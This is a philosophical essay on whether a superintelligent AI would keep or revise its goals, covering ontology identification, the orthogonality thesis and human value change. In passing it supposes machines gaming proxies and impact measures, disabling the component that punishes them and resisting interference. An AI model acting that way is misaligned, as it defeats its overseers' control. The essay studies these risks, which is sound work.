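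De Blanc proposes a way of carrying a utility function from an old model to a new one. He considers models with a finite number of states. Each model gives the probability that an action will lead from one state to another, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The procedure has five steps:

1. The programmers assign a utility U to every state of the old model.
2. The agent considers a possible translation, φ, which turns each new state into a set of probabilities for the old states. It also considers a translation in the other direction.
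3. It tests the two translations by using each model to imitate the other. To predict what an action will do in the new model, it translates the present state into old terms, applies the action in the old model, and translates the result back. It also checks whether the two models, once translated, predict the same sensor readings.
4. It measures each error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another. It then looks for the pair of translations with the smallest total error.
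5. It gives each new state the average utility of the old states it translates into:

V(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U(old state), summed over the old states.

*Ontology identification*, an online reference article about this problem, describes a machine whose goal is to make diamonds, which are crystals of carbon. Its makers knew about atoms but not about nuclei. The machine discovers that some carbon atoms, called carbon-14, have two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12. They form the same chemical bonds but are heavier, and the machine has to decide whether they count as carbon.

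Suppose the machine is dealing with a single atom. In the old model, the atom is either carbon, worth 10 points, or not carbon, worth nothing. In the new model, it is carbon-12, carbon-14 or nitrogen. The machine can only wait and run a chemical test, which distinguishes carbon from nitrogen but not carbon-12 from carbon-14. Let p be the probability that φ translates carbon-14 as "carbon".

| New state | Translated as "carbon" | Translated as "not carbon" | New utility |
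|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-12 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Carbon-14 | p | 1 − p | 10p |
| Nitrogen | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The chemical test gives the same result for both kinds of carbon, so p = 1 matches the sensor readings best. But carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of any quantity of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. In the old model, carbon always stays carbon. If each step of the models lasts 5,700 years, a carbon-14 atom is equally likely to be carbon or nitrogen at the next step, and the old model matches this best when p = ½. The total error is smallest when p is about 0.76, which makes a carbon-14 atom worth 7.6 points.

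The answer depends on the length of the step. If a step lasts one day, hardly any carbon-14 decays, so p is almost 1 and the atom is worth almost 10 points. If a step lasts a million years, nearly all of it decays, so p is about ½ and the atom is worth about 5. Suppose someone offers the machine three carbon-12 atoms for four carbon-14 atoms. With one-day steps, it values its four at almost 40 points and refuses, but with million-year steps, it values them at about 20 and accepts.

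The goal of having carbon does not determine how long a step should be. The longer steps also seem to give a wrong answer, because a machine that plans ahead will already allow for the decay when it predicts how much carbon it will have. Matching only the sensor readings could fix this. But if the machine then acquired a device for weighing atoms, its readings would distinguish the two kinds of carbon, and someone would have to decide whether weight matters. *Ontology identification* compares the problem to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities that people value in one another and lack others. Even complete knowledge of a chimpanzee's brain would not settle how much to care about it.

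In de Blanc's own example, an agent thinks that its corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then learns that the corridor has five. De Blanc ran his procedure ten times from random starting points and found several translations that no small adjustment could improve. The best of them matched the ends of the two corridors and split the new middle square about equally between the old second and third squares. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1, and every other square got 0.

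Most people would expect this result, but de Blanc mentions a less natural alternative, which is to stand one step from the right-hand end because the corridor is longer than the agent thought. In the old corridor, "the right-hand end" and "three steps from the left-hand end" were the same square, so a utility function that gave that square 1 point did not distinguish between the two descriptions. In the longer corridor, they refer to different squares. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large models.

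### Whether the old goal can choose its own translation

Omohundro or Bostrom could reply that the agent will choose the translation that best serves its present goal, as it would with any other change to itself. Suppose the diamond machine is considering two translations, an inclusive one that counts carbon-14 and a strict one that does not. It will make 100 atoms of carbon-12 and 50 of carbon-14 if it adopts the inclusive one, or 120 atoms of carbon-12 and none of carbon-14 if it adopts the strict one.

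| How the machine counts carbon | It adopts the inclusive translation | It adopts the strict translation |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds count | 150 | 120 |
| Only carbon-12 counts | 100 | 120 |

Each translation is best when judged by its own way of counting. The machine cannot use its present goal to choose between them, because that goal assigns no value to carbon-14 until the machine has chosen a translation. The goal does rule out translations that get the clear cases wrong, such as one that counts nitrogen and ignores carbon-12.

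The machine could also weigh the two translations by how likely each is to be right. If it gives the inclusive translation a probability w of being right, it expects 100 + 50w atoms from adopting it and 120 from adopting the strict one, so it should adopt the inclusive one if w is more than 0.4. Petersen discusses a similar proposal, favoured by Bostrom, in which an agent averages over many possible utility functions, weighting each by its probability of being the right one. As Petersen says, this leaves most of the problem unsolved, since someone still has to specify what makes a utility function right.

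An agent that scored its future by whichever translation it ended up with would do worse, because it could decide that everything was carbon and stop working. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes a similar danger in machines designed to disturb the world as little as possible. Such a machine measures disturbance using its own model of the world, so it has an incentive to alter the model until the measured disturbance is small.

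Petersen thinks the machine would look for the most coherent set of goals and beliefs, treating all of them as open to question. It would also consider what its designers wanted paperclips for. He argues that a machine has to cooperate with its future selves and its descendants, and that it will see no sharp line between them and the people who made it. The machine would therefore make useful paperclips and, by extending the same reasoning to everyone's goals, might behave ethically. He puts the chance that any superintelligence would turn out this way at about 30 per cent.

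The argument is weakest where it moves from an agent's concern for its descendants to concern for its designers. A paperclip maximiser cares about its future selves because they will make paperclips, which gives it no reason to care what its designers wanted. It might consult them if they had told it to, but *ontology identification* notes that it might then have trouble identifying them. If it thinks of programmers as things made of fundamental carbon atoms, it will lose track of them when it learns that carbon atoms have parts.

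Coherence also leaves too many possibilities open. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that warmth never existed and stop caring about it, or keep caring about it and accept that it consists of moving particles. Both attitudes are consistent, and someone who had fully adopted either would see no reason to switch. Arbital recommends the second as a default, so that if something valuable turns out to consist of certain parts, the parts inherit its value.

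This is sensible advice, and it would let the diamond machine keep its goal after discovering that carbon nuclei contain six protons. It is less useful when one thing turns out to be two. Arbital gives the example of people who had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as a single kind of warmth. After learning that these have different causes, they might value both or feel differently about one.

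### Goals that survive a change of theory

Some concepts may carry over to a new theory, whatever that theory is. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may explain them with different hidden quantities. Each agent's hidden quantity must account for every connection between the two sets, so that anyone who knew it could learn nothing more about one set from the other. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's quantity will determine hers, whichever quantity he uses.

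Wentworth and Lorell show that Alice has this guarantee if and only if each set of observations alone reveals her quantity. The condition is sufficient because anything that both sets reveal is a connection between them, and Bob's quantity accounts for all such connections. It is necessary because Bob might use either set of observations as his hidden quantity, so Alice's quantity must be recoverable from each.

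Their standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled into equilibrium. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, so we can learn it from either one, and once we know it, the details of one portion give us no further information about the other. De Blanc also used temperature as an example of a goal that might lose its meaning as an agent learns. If Alice is the temperature machine before it learns quantum physics and Bob is the same machine afterwards, the theorem implies that the new model still determines the old quantity, provided the two models agree about the observations in question.

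That proviso matters, because a new theory usually attracts attention by predicting something different. Wentworth and Lorell allow Alice and Bob to disagree about other observations, but the guarantee does not cover those. For instance, it would not determine how the diamond machine should value carbon-14 once the machine could weigh atoms. Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version of the result and point out that concepts of this kind do not always exist. Temperature is a promising candidate, much more so than a person's concept of a paperclip.

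Builders might try to avoid the problem by describing a goal in the most basic terms available. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, holds that everything is an arrangement of elementary particles, and worries that people would then have to define "life" and "meaning" precisely in terms of particle arrangements. Totschnig objects that particles, positions and times are themselves terms of a theory. A goal stated in those terms stays precise only until the physics changes, while one stated in everyday language should survive most such changes, though it is vague at the edges.

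*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, a LessWrong post from 2020, suggests that an agent could assign values directly to events it can think about, such as someone making a paperclip, without first describing the whole universe in terms of quarks. The goal could then stay the same even if the theory of quarks changed. A reviewer whose assessment was published with the post agrees that the problem is real but finds only a hint of a solution, because the post does not explain what language the agent uses to describe events or how it revises their values as it learns. The reviewer prefers infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps utility functions but has its own drawbacks.

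Builders could also define the goal by what the agent's sensors report, since these reports keep their form when the agent's theory changes. De Blanc rejects this because builders want changes in the world, and sensor reports are only a proxy for them. For example, a machine whose goal was to have its camera show diamonds could achieve it by holding up a photograph of diamonds.

A goal can also keep its meaning by never adapting to what the agent learns. *Ontology identification* describes a machine that cares only about diamonds made of carbon atoms that have no parts. When it learns that atoms have parts, it becomes indifferent to nearly everything it believes might be real. It acts on the remote chance that it lives in a universe of indivisible atoms, where a giant computer is feeding it false evidence of quantum physics. The machine could accept modern physics and use it as well as anyone,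 so its rigid goal need not make it a worse scientist, although Deutsch would expect it to. But its makers would get diamonds from it only by accident.

### Reinterpretation and revision

Defenders of fixed goals can say that a machine still trying to make as many paperclips as possible has the same goal, even if it applies that goal differently. Totschnig replies that nobody can predict how a superhuman mind will understand those words, and that a machine that reinterprets its goal is, for practical purposes, deciding for itself what the goal will be.

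He is right that keeping a goal's wording the same guarantees very little. Even the engineers' scoring rule U, stored in protected memory, could end up giving high scores to different things. If U counts whatever the creative part of the machine labels "paperclip", a change in how that part applies the label will change what the machine makes. If U counts a kind of object that no longer appears in the machine's model, every future may score zero.

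An agent's work can change unpredictably without the agent choosing a new purpose. Suppose that a doctor in 1880 devoted her life to curing consumption. In 1882 Robert Koch announced that a bacterium caused it, and she turned her attention to the bacterium. She could not have foreseen this change in her work, but her purpose stayed the same. She would have had a real choice to make about patients who had the same cough and wasting but not the bacterium. She might keep treating them and say that she had always wanted to help people with those symptoms, or send them elsewhere and say that she had always wanted to cure one disease. Before 1882 neither claim would have been clearly true.

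A short 2015 essay, *What's a good ontology?*, goes further than Totschnig and claims that, in general, changing one's ontology is changing one's values. Its examples are that someone who doesn't believe civil rights exist can't give them priority, and that nobody could have wanted to explore other planets before learning that there were any. The planets example is weaker, because a person who has always loved exploring can learn of a new place to explore without acquiring a new value. In the civil rights example, the goal does stop guiding a person who no longer believes in its object, but that person has dropped it because of a belief about what exists, and may still think that civil rights would be worth defending if there were any.

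Reinterpreting a goal is not revising it in Deutsch's sense. When the diamond machine decides whether to count carbon-14, it has found a gap in its goal but nothing wrong with wanting diamonds. Reinterpretation is also compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because a goal that leaves some cases undecided is still a goal.

The argument does show that being fixed is a matter of degree. A goal can stay fixed for clear cases while the agent decides unclear ones on grounds that the goal does not supply, and many such decisions could take the goal far from where it began. Bostrom accepts part of this. In a passage from his 2014 book that Totschnig quotes, he says that an AI may go through the equivalent of scientific revolutions, and hopes for "an essentially unchanging final value" that the AI understands better as it learns. He says that how to achieve this is an open question.

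This lends some support to Deutsch's more modest claim that nobody could know beforehand what a creative machine would end up doing. Even with a protected goal, the paperclip physicist would be unpredictable if it might discover that the goal was ambiguous. Petersen's question of whether useless clips count could also lead it further than the question about carbon-14. To answer it, the physicist might ask what paperclips are for, and then whether that purpose is worth serving. Totschnig believes that any general intelligence would ask this and act on the answer, but a machine can understand what paperclips are for without caring about that purpose.

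## Whether an agent that understands its goal can judge it mistaken

Totschnig admits that it is hard to say how far a machine would reinterpret its goal as it learned. His second argument, which he calls incontrovertible, does not depend on the answer.

1. A general intelligence understands the world in general, including its own makeup and history.
2. It therefore understands what goals are.
3. A goal is "not a brute fact". It has authority over an agent only if some value or principle supports it.
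4. A general intelligence will therefore ask whether any value it recognises supports its own goal, and will drop the goal if none does.

Therefore nobody can count on such a machine to keep the goal that its makers gave it.

This question does not arise for a self-driving car, because it can learn only about traffic. In Totschnig's view, Omohundro and Bostrom wrongly imagine that a superhuman mind would be like such a machine. He concludes with good news, that people need not fear a paperclip maximiser, and bad news, that they cannot hope for a superhuman servant that stays under their control.

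The third premise doesn't sufficiently support the fourth. Imagine an anthropologist in a village where people think a promise binds only if the speaker has one hand on a certain stone. She learns the rule and can predict which promises the villagers will keep, but she doesn't conclude that she may break the promises she made at home. The paperclip physicist could similarly learn that people justify their goals by their values, and that they often drop goals they cannot justify. This would help it bargain with doctors over steel, but it could know this about people without applying the same standard to its own goal.

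Totschnig would answer that the machine knows that any goal, including its own, has no authority without a supporting value. Even if he is right, such a goal can still control what an agent does. A man who is terrified of spiders may know that the one in his bath is harmless and still not get in. Similarly, the physicist could agree that nobody has any reason to make paperclips and go on making them, if its behavior never depended on a belief that they were worth making.

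Another difficulty is what supports the values. If every value needs the support of another, no goal has authority, whether it is a person's or the machine's. If some values need no support, the value the machine places on paperclips might be one of them. Totschnig himself reports a version of Bostrom's argument to this effect: only a higher-ranking goal could justify changing a final goal, and by definition no goal ranks higher. The third premise amounts to the claim that no goal is final in this sense, but Totschnig does not show that a machine with such a goal is impossible to build.

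Totschnig does name four places where a machine might look for values, each of which some philosophers have taken to be their source: the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will. He expects a general intelligence to change its original goal on all four views, but it is hard to see why it would on the last two. If the physicist looks into its origins, it will find engineers who wanted paperclips, and its own will is also to make paperclips. The objective world and reason are more promising places to find a value that would count against making them.

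The argument works best for a machine that holds its goal as an opinion. If the physicist made paperclips because it believed they were the most valuable things in the universe, it could discover that it had no good grounds for this belief and would then have a reason to stop. Deutsch's view that objectives are ideas implies that creative minds hold all their goals this way. But a rule that scores plans by the number of paperclips they produce contains no claim that paperclips are valuable, so there is no such claim in the rule for the machine to find mistaken.

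### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear the paperclip machine use "intelligence" in two senses. In their reconstruction, the first premise of the usual argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI might cause human extinction.

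They think that both premises are true when read charitably, but that each relies on a different sense of "intelligence". The premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, which resembles human intelligence but exceeds it in virtually every domain. People can reflect on their goals, so a machine with this kind of intelligence could too. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, which finds ways of reaching a goal and never examines the goal itself. The conclusion does not follow, because nobody has shown that one machine would have both the power the first premise describes and the indifference to ethics the second allows.

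Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence alone would make a machine so dangerous. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but threatens nobody because its planning covers only the board. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because its planning also covers its power supply and its opponents. They describe this shift beyond the board as moving between frames, where a frame is the set of things an agent treats as relevant to a problem. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep deciding what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war.

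They ask why a machine that can extend its reasoning from the chessboard to the electricity grid would stop short of considering whether winning matters. They imagine an improved AlphaGo that can realise it will not win if someone turns it off, but supposedly cannot realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, and they find this limit arbitrary.

A general who gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war has reconsidered only a means, which suggests that being able to revise a plan isn't enough to question the goal it serves. A machine that wants to win a game has a reason to think about anything that affects its chances, including the electricity grid that powers it. It may also have a reason to think about whether winning matters, for instance to persuade an opponent to resign, but it would still be doing so in order to win.

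In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström distinguishes between a machine's ability to consider a thought and its ability to conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that a person can, including the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. But it won't conclude that this is true, because being intelligent includes avoiding false conclusions.

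Müller and Cannon's list includes the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström says that if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, this thought is false, because the number of wins is one of the things held equal. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, or more suffering, the machine can see that the thought is true and still ask why it should care. Müller and Cannon presumably mean something that is bad whatever the machine wants. Their argument therefore depends on whether anything is bad in that sense, and on whether knowing about it would influence the machine.

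### Four ways to keep a bizarre goal

Müller and Cannon consider four things that someone might say about a general intelligence with a bizarre goal:

- It is unable to reflect on its goals.
- It is able to reflect on them, but would not.
- It would reflect on them, but never revise them.
- It would revise them, but not act on the revised goals.

They object that all four conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. But this shows only that a general intelligence can do this, not that every one must, just as the fact that people sleep doesn't show that a superintelligence must sleep.

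Häggström agrees with them that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, because otherwise it would be worse than people at something important. He is less sure how often it would reflect on its final goals. People seem to find it useful to step back from their lives occasionally, and they do it more than other animals. Extrapolating "wildly", he suggests that a superintelligence would do it even more, but this might depend on the machine's design.

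Häggström defends Bostrom mainly on the third possibility, using the argument from goal-content integrity. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal can judge only by how many paperclips would result, so it should nearly always keep its goal. He allows for exceptions like those he described with Miller and Yampolskiy, in which someone rewards or threatens the machine.

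The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a brilliant machine could not rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips by some deeper measure. Häggström replied that the goal of a machine that did this would always have been to make paperclips until something worthier turned up. He later concedes that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which Lindenfors was questioning. The reply would also fit every change of mind, just as the hedonistic agent's changing goals can be redescribed as a single deeper goal.

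Häggström rejects the fourth possibility as a contradiction, because by a machine's goal he means whatever it acts to achieve. But this definition settles only how to describe the case. A machine might conclude that paperclips are not worth making, argue this persuasively in an essay, and still go on making them. Häggström would say that it has not revised its goal, while Müller and Cannon would say that it has moral insight without moral motivation. They doubt that this combination is possible but do not rule it out. On either description, the machine would be as dangerous as before.

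*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, relies on the same distinction. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do. The orthogonality thesis allows this, because it separates intelligence from final goals, not from skill at moral reasoning. A machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips could use that skill to write excellent ethics papers, if the papers earned money to buy steel for the paperclips.

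### Hume, Kant and making ends specific

People disagree about whether reasoning can also lead an agent to new final goals. David Hume thought it could not. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that reason discovers facts and finds means, and that only a desire or some other passion can move anyone to act. He called reason the "slave of the passions", and said it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger.

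Hume allowed that we can loosely call a desire unreasonable if it depends on a false belief. Someone who wants to collect phlogiston is mistaken, because phlogiston doesn't exist. But the paperclip physicist knows that paperclips exist and how to make them, so on Hume's view it has made no mistake. A follower of Hume can say, as EpistemicHope does, that people who criticise their own ends are only testing some of their desires against others.

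Immanuel Kant thought that reason could set goals as well as work out how to achieve them. Totschnig takes his idea of full autonomy from Kant, who held that an autonomous agent gives itself the law on which it acts. Christine Korsgaard developed a modern version of this view in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that a self-conscious being can step back from any desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. In her view, letting the strongest desire determine what it does would also be a decision, so the being has to endorse what it is doing in order to act at all.

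If the physicist is self-conscious in this way, it has to ask whether it can endorse making paperclips, but it is less clear what would make it answer no. One of Kant's tests is whether an agent could want everyone to act on the same principle, and the physicist would want everyone to make paperclips. Another of his principles forbids using people merely as means, which rules out using them as material for paperclips. But a Kantian has to show that the physicist would be reasoning badly if it rejected that principle.

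Some philosophers have tried to show this. *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis, mentions Alan Gewirth's argument that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being. Gewirth reasoned roughly that an agent needs freedom and well-being to achieve anything, so it has to claim a right to them. It claims this right because it is an agent with purposes, and other agents have purposes too, so consistency requires it to grant other agents the same right.

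The doubtful step is from needing something to claiming a right to it. A burglar needs the homeowner to stay asleep, but he doesn't think the homeowner has a duty to. The paperclip physicist could likewise do everything possible to stop people from interfering with it, without believing that interference would wrong it. It would then be claiming no right that consistency required it to extend to others.

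A Kantian might reply that something which never asks whether its ends are justified is not really an agent. This may be the right way to use the word "agent", but the machine would be just as effective at turning materials, including people, into paperclips.

The philosopher Henry Richardson gives a different account in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), arguing that people often deliberate about final ends by making vague ones more specific. Suppose that a man wants, for its own sake, to be a good father. His firm offers him a job that would pay for better schools but keep him away all week. He decides that being a good father to his children means being at home with them, and turns the job down. For him, being at home is part of being a good father, not a means to it. He has made his original end more specific without replacing it.

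This reasoning has standards, although no higher end determines the answer. Whatever satisfies the specific end has to count as satisfying the vague one, and the specific end should fit with the man's other commitments. Richardson gives a plausible example of a kind of reasoning that Hume seemed to leave out. He also offers a way to improve a final end without first finding the supporting value that Totschnig requires.

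The method would do little to reform the paperclip physicist. It could help the machine decide whether a clip too small to hold paper counts, but no specification of "make as many paperclips as possible" amounts to "preserve the forests". The machine also has no other goals that its decisions must fit. A machine told to serve humanity would have much more to specify, and could end up far from what its makers expected without judging its original goal mistaken.

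### If there are moral truths

If it is a fact that turning people into paperclips is wrong, a superintelligence might find this out as it finds out other facts. Häggström argues that this would reform it only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them acts on them. He calls this the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical about it, but admits that if it holds, most of his defence of the paperclip maximiser fails.

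Even then, people might not be safe. Häggström notes that if pleasure is the only thing that matters, a moral superintelligence might replace human beings with an arrangement of matter that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they do not advocate it.

The third condition is the most doubtful. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that objective moral truths exist. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right must have some motivation to do it, while 45 per cent favoured the opposite view. Many internalists also think that only psychologically normal or fully rational people must have this motivation, or that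 other motives can outweigh it.

Dung argues that even the strongest form of internalism would not make a superintelligence behave morally. He considers an amoralist, someone who understands moral theory well and gives others good advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists accept that people can behave like this, but say that an amoralist who calls killing wrong either isn't sincerely making a moral judgement or doesn't fully grasp the concept. Dung concludes that if a superintelligence says killing is wrong and then kills everyone, internalism implies only that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

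An internalist could insist that the machine lacks some knowledge, as a person born blind may know all the physics of colour without knowing what red looks like. The machine would then not be a superintelligence in the sense of surpassing people in every domain. But it might not need that knowledge to predict what people will do or to design better weapons. The knowledge would protect people only if the machine could not become powerful without it.

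### What Bostrom's definition protects

Bostrom doesn't have to choose among these theories, because his narrow definition of intelligence could apply even to Parfit's imagined man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man's preference doesn't come from any false belief. He knows how much an operation on Tuesday will hurt, that he is the one who will suffer, and that when Tuesday comes he will mind the pain as much as anyone.

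| View of reasoning about ends | What is wrong with the man's preference | Why he could still plan perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Humean | Nothing that reason can detect | Planning needs only desires and true beliefs |
| Kantian | He could not endorse it if he reflected properly | Planning does not require him to reflect on it |
| Specification | It is an arbitrary way to specify a concern for his own comfort | He can plan for an arbitrary end as well as for any other |

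Bostrom says that Hume's theory would support the orthogonality thesis, but that the thesis could be true without it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. A very intelligent agent might also never acquire those beliefs. Or someone might build a powerful planner in which nothing corresponds to a human belief or desire.

Bostrom has a good reason for defining intelligence so narrowly. He wants to know what powerful machines would do, and a machine could have enormous effects even if it failed every philosopher's test of rationality. But the definition limits what the thesis can tell us. The thesis is that skill at finding means can go with almost any final goal, which leaves open how much of that skill a mind can have without also becoming able to criticise its goals. Parfit stipulates that the man is normal apart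 from his attitude to Tuesdays, and Bostrom asks us to suppose that he also plans flawlessly, but neither has to explain how the man learned to plan.

Dung says that to undermine the thesis, a critic would have to show that a mind needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. He discusses a suggestion of this kind from the philosopher Peter Railton, who thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other. Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, builders might be unable to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without seriously damaging its general intelligence. Railton claims only that an immoral superintelligence might not be what people get by default, not that one is impossible.

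Deutsch's claim has a similar form, since he thinks a mind can't create new explanations unless it can change its goals. Bostrom's definition doesn't refute either claim, but it does mean that anyone arguing against the paperclip maximiser has to show that the machine would be bad at planning or physics, not just that its goal is absurd.

### Goals that no efficient agent could have

Armstrong calls the kind of intelligence that concerns him "efficiency", and tries to show how much someone must believe to deny the orthogonality thesis. He grants that the thesis is false if taken literally, for much the same reasons that led Bostrom to write "more or less". He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down.

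*General purpose intelligence* argues that anyone who denies the remaining claim must hold that there is some goal G that no efficient agent in the real world could have. Even a designer with unlimited time and intelligence would then fail to build such an agent, as would a human society that spent a million years trying. The society could not even pursue G effectively itself, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

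Suppose G is to make as many paperclips as possible, and a powerful being threatens to destroy humanity unless people pursue G. They would open mines, build factories and study metals, and they would probably become very good at making paperclips. A critic who says that no efficient system can pursue paperclips has to explain why humanity could.

The critic can reply that the people's final goal is to survive, and that they would stop making paperclips if the threat went away. Armstrong suggests putting both sides of the arrangement into one machine. A simple part counts the paperclips and punishes the clever part if there are too few. The clever part works to avoid punishment, so the whole machine behaves as if it wanted paperclips. But the clever part has a reason to disable the simple part, for the same reason that Omohundro expects machines to get round barriers. This makes the design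 least convincing for the most intelligent machines.

Armstrong has a better argument that uses an oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Someone could connect it to a less intelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips. That machine would ask the oracle what each of its plans would lead to, then carry out the one that would produce the most paperclips. Together they would amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. If this combination is impossible, either nobody can build an oracle or its answers somehow become unavailable to anyone with the wrong goal.

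This is a serious problem for Totschnig, because the part of the system that chooses the goal need not understand what goals are. It is less of a problem for Deutsch. If someone in 1900 had asked the oracle how to produce unlimited electricity, it would have had to discover nuclear physics. Deutsch would say that anything capable of that discovery is a person, who might refuse to answer or become interested in something else. Armstrong assumes that an oracle can be as creative as necessary and still do the same job reliably forever, which Deutsch denies.

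In a note introducing *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong says he wants to make his opponents argue for, rather than assume, the view that a smart enough AI would discover the right morality. That is a reasonable demand, and his argument is strong against anyone who thinks all superintelligent machines would come to share one set of goals. He points out that designers who wanted their machines to have other goals would do everything they could to prevent this.

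Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, imagines a machine's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could end at almost any goal. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is right, every path ends at the one morally correct goal. Häggström also mentions the possibility that the path never ends, which is closest to what Deutsch expects of a mind that keeps finding faults in its own ideas.

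## What human beings show about inborn and lasting goals

Deutsch thinks people start with aims they did not choose and change them as they find faults in them, as he expects AGIs to do. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, he told the podcast host Sam Harris that people are born with desires and aversions and immediately begin to improve them. By the time they grow up, some have chosen never to have sex, and some "decide never to eat". His favourite example is parachuting. People have an inborn fear of heights, but because they know the parachute will probably open, they can turn the fear into fun.

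He thinks it makes no difference whether an aim comes from a person's genes. He told Patel that some of the mind's software may be genetic, but that this only means it is there at the beginning. He told Naval that babies change their inborn behaviour as they solve their own problems.

People on hunger strike decide not to eat. In 1981 Bobby Sands, an Irish republican prisoner, refused food for 66 days and died. Many more people decide to use contraception. In a 1999 post, *The fittest memes*, Deutsch points out that the idea of family planning spread throughout the twentieth century even though people who adopted it had fewer children. Ideas pass from mind to mind, so people who held the older ideal of a large family mostly raised more potential converts to the new idea.

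These cases show that an inborn desire need not determine what someone does. Deutsch wants to draw a stronger conclusion from them. He rejects the view that people judge each aim by a deeper one until they reach a bedrock, such as food and sex, that cannot change because there is no deeper aim to judge it by. Sands shows that the desire for food does not always override other aims. But he starved himself because he wanted the government to treat republican prisoners as political prisoners, and his death does not show that he could have given up that aim too.

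### Many desires and no single goal

Yudkowsky accepts the same facts about people and explains them differently. In his essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, on the website Read the Sequences, he asks why evolution, which favours whatever genes leave the most copies, produced a species that invented condoms. He answers that people never evolved the goal of spreading their genes. An early animal could not work out that eating sugary food in autumn would help it to survive the winter and have young the next summer, so it evolved a taste for sugar. When animals later evolved the ability to plan ahead, they used it to get the things they already liked. In his account, evolution's single standard had produced many separate desires.

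On this account, a couple who use contraception never had an inborn goal of having as many children as possible, so they are not overriding one. They want sex but don't want a baby this year. An article in the magazine Discover makes a similar point about people who adopt unrelated children. Harris suggested to Deutsch that if men wanted what was best for their genes, they would spend all their time donating to sperm banks. Deutsch welcomed this as support for his view, but it fits Yudkowsky's better, because hardly any of the men who stay away from sperm banks ever had a goal of fathering thousands of children to criticise and reject.

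Yudkowsky thinks a creature that cared only about spreading its genes is possible in principle. It would not need an appetite, because it would eat once it understood that starving creatures don't reproduce. It would give up sweets as soon as they reduced its chances of reproducing. Nobody has observed such a creature, so we cannot learn from human history whether it would keep its goal after a thousand years of thought.

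Omohundro and Bostrom give similar explanations for why people change what they pursue. In Totschnig's summary of their view, someone who leaves politics to devote herself to her family has a muddle of instincts and social influences, and different ones prevail at different times. Bostrom adds that people may let their values drift because they don't know exactly what they are, and that some may change a final goal to make their goals more consistent. A machine with one clearly specified goal would have neither of these reasons to change it.

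Totschnig concedes that this is probably true of some people, but he thinks others change direction because their view of where value comes from has changed. Leo Tolstoy is a likely example. In *A Confession*, written around 1880, he recalls that at about fifty he had a loving family, a large estate and great fame. He would start planning improvements to the estate and then ask himself what they were for. He could not say what would follow if he became more famous than Shakespeare. He came close to suicide, turned to a religious life modelled on that of the peasants, and later gave up the copyright in his newer books.

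Totschnig could say that no rival desire had defeated Tolstoy's ambition. Tolstoy had what he wanted and could no longer see what made it worth having. Bostrom could reply that Tolstoy, by his own account, had also wanted a life whose meaning death would not destroy, and that this desire grew stronger as he aged. Both accounts fit, because a biographer can nearly always find some earlier wish that a new purpose satisfies. Someone who had only one final goal and dropped it after reflection would count strongly against Bostrom, but Tolstoy was not such a person, and there is no clear record of anyone who was.

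### How much people's values change

Conversions like Tolstoy's are unusual, but psychologists have also measured how ordinary people's values change over several years. Many of them use Shalom Schwartz's theory, which distinguishes ten basic values, such as achievement, security and benevolence. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

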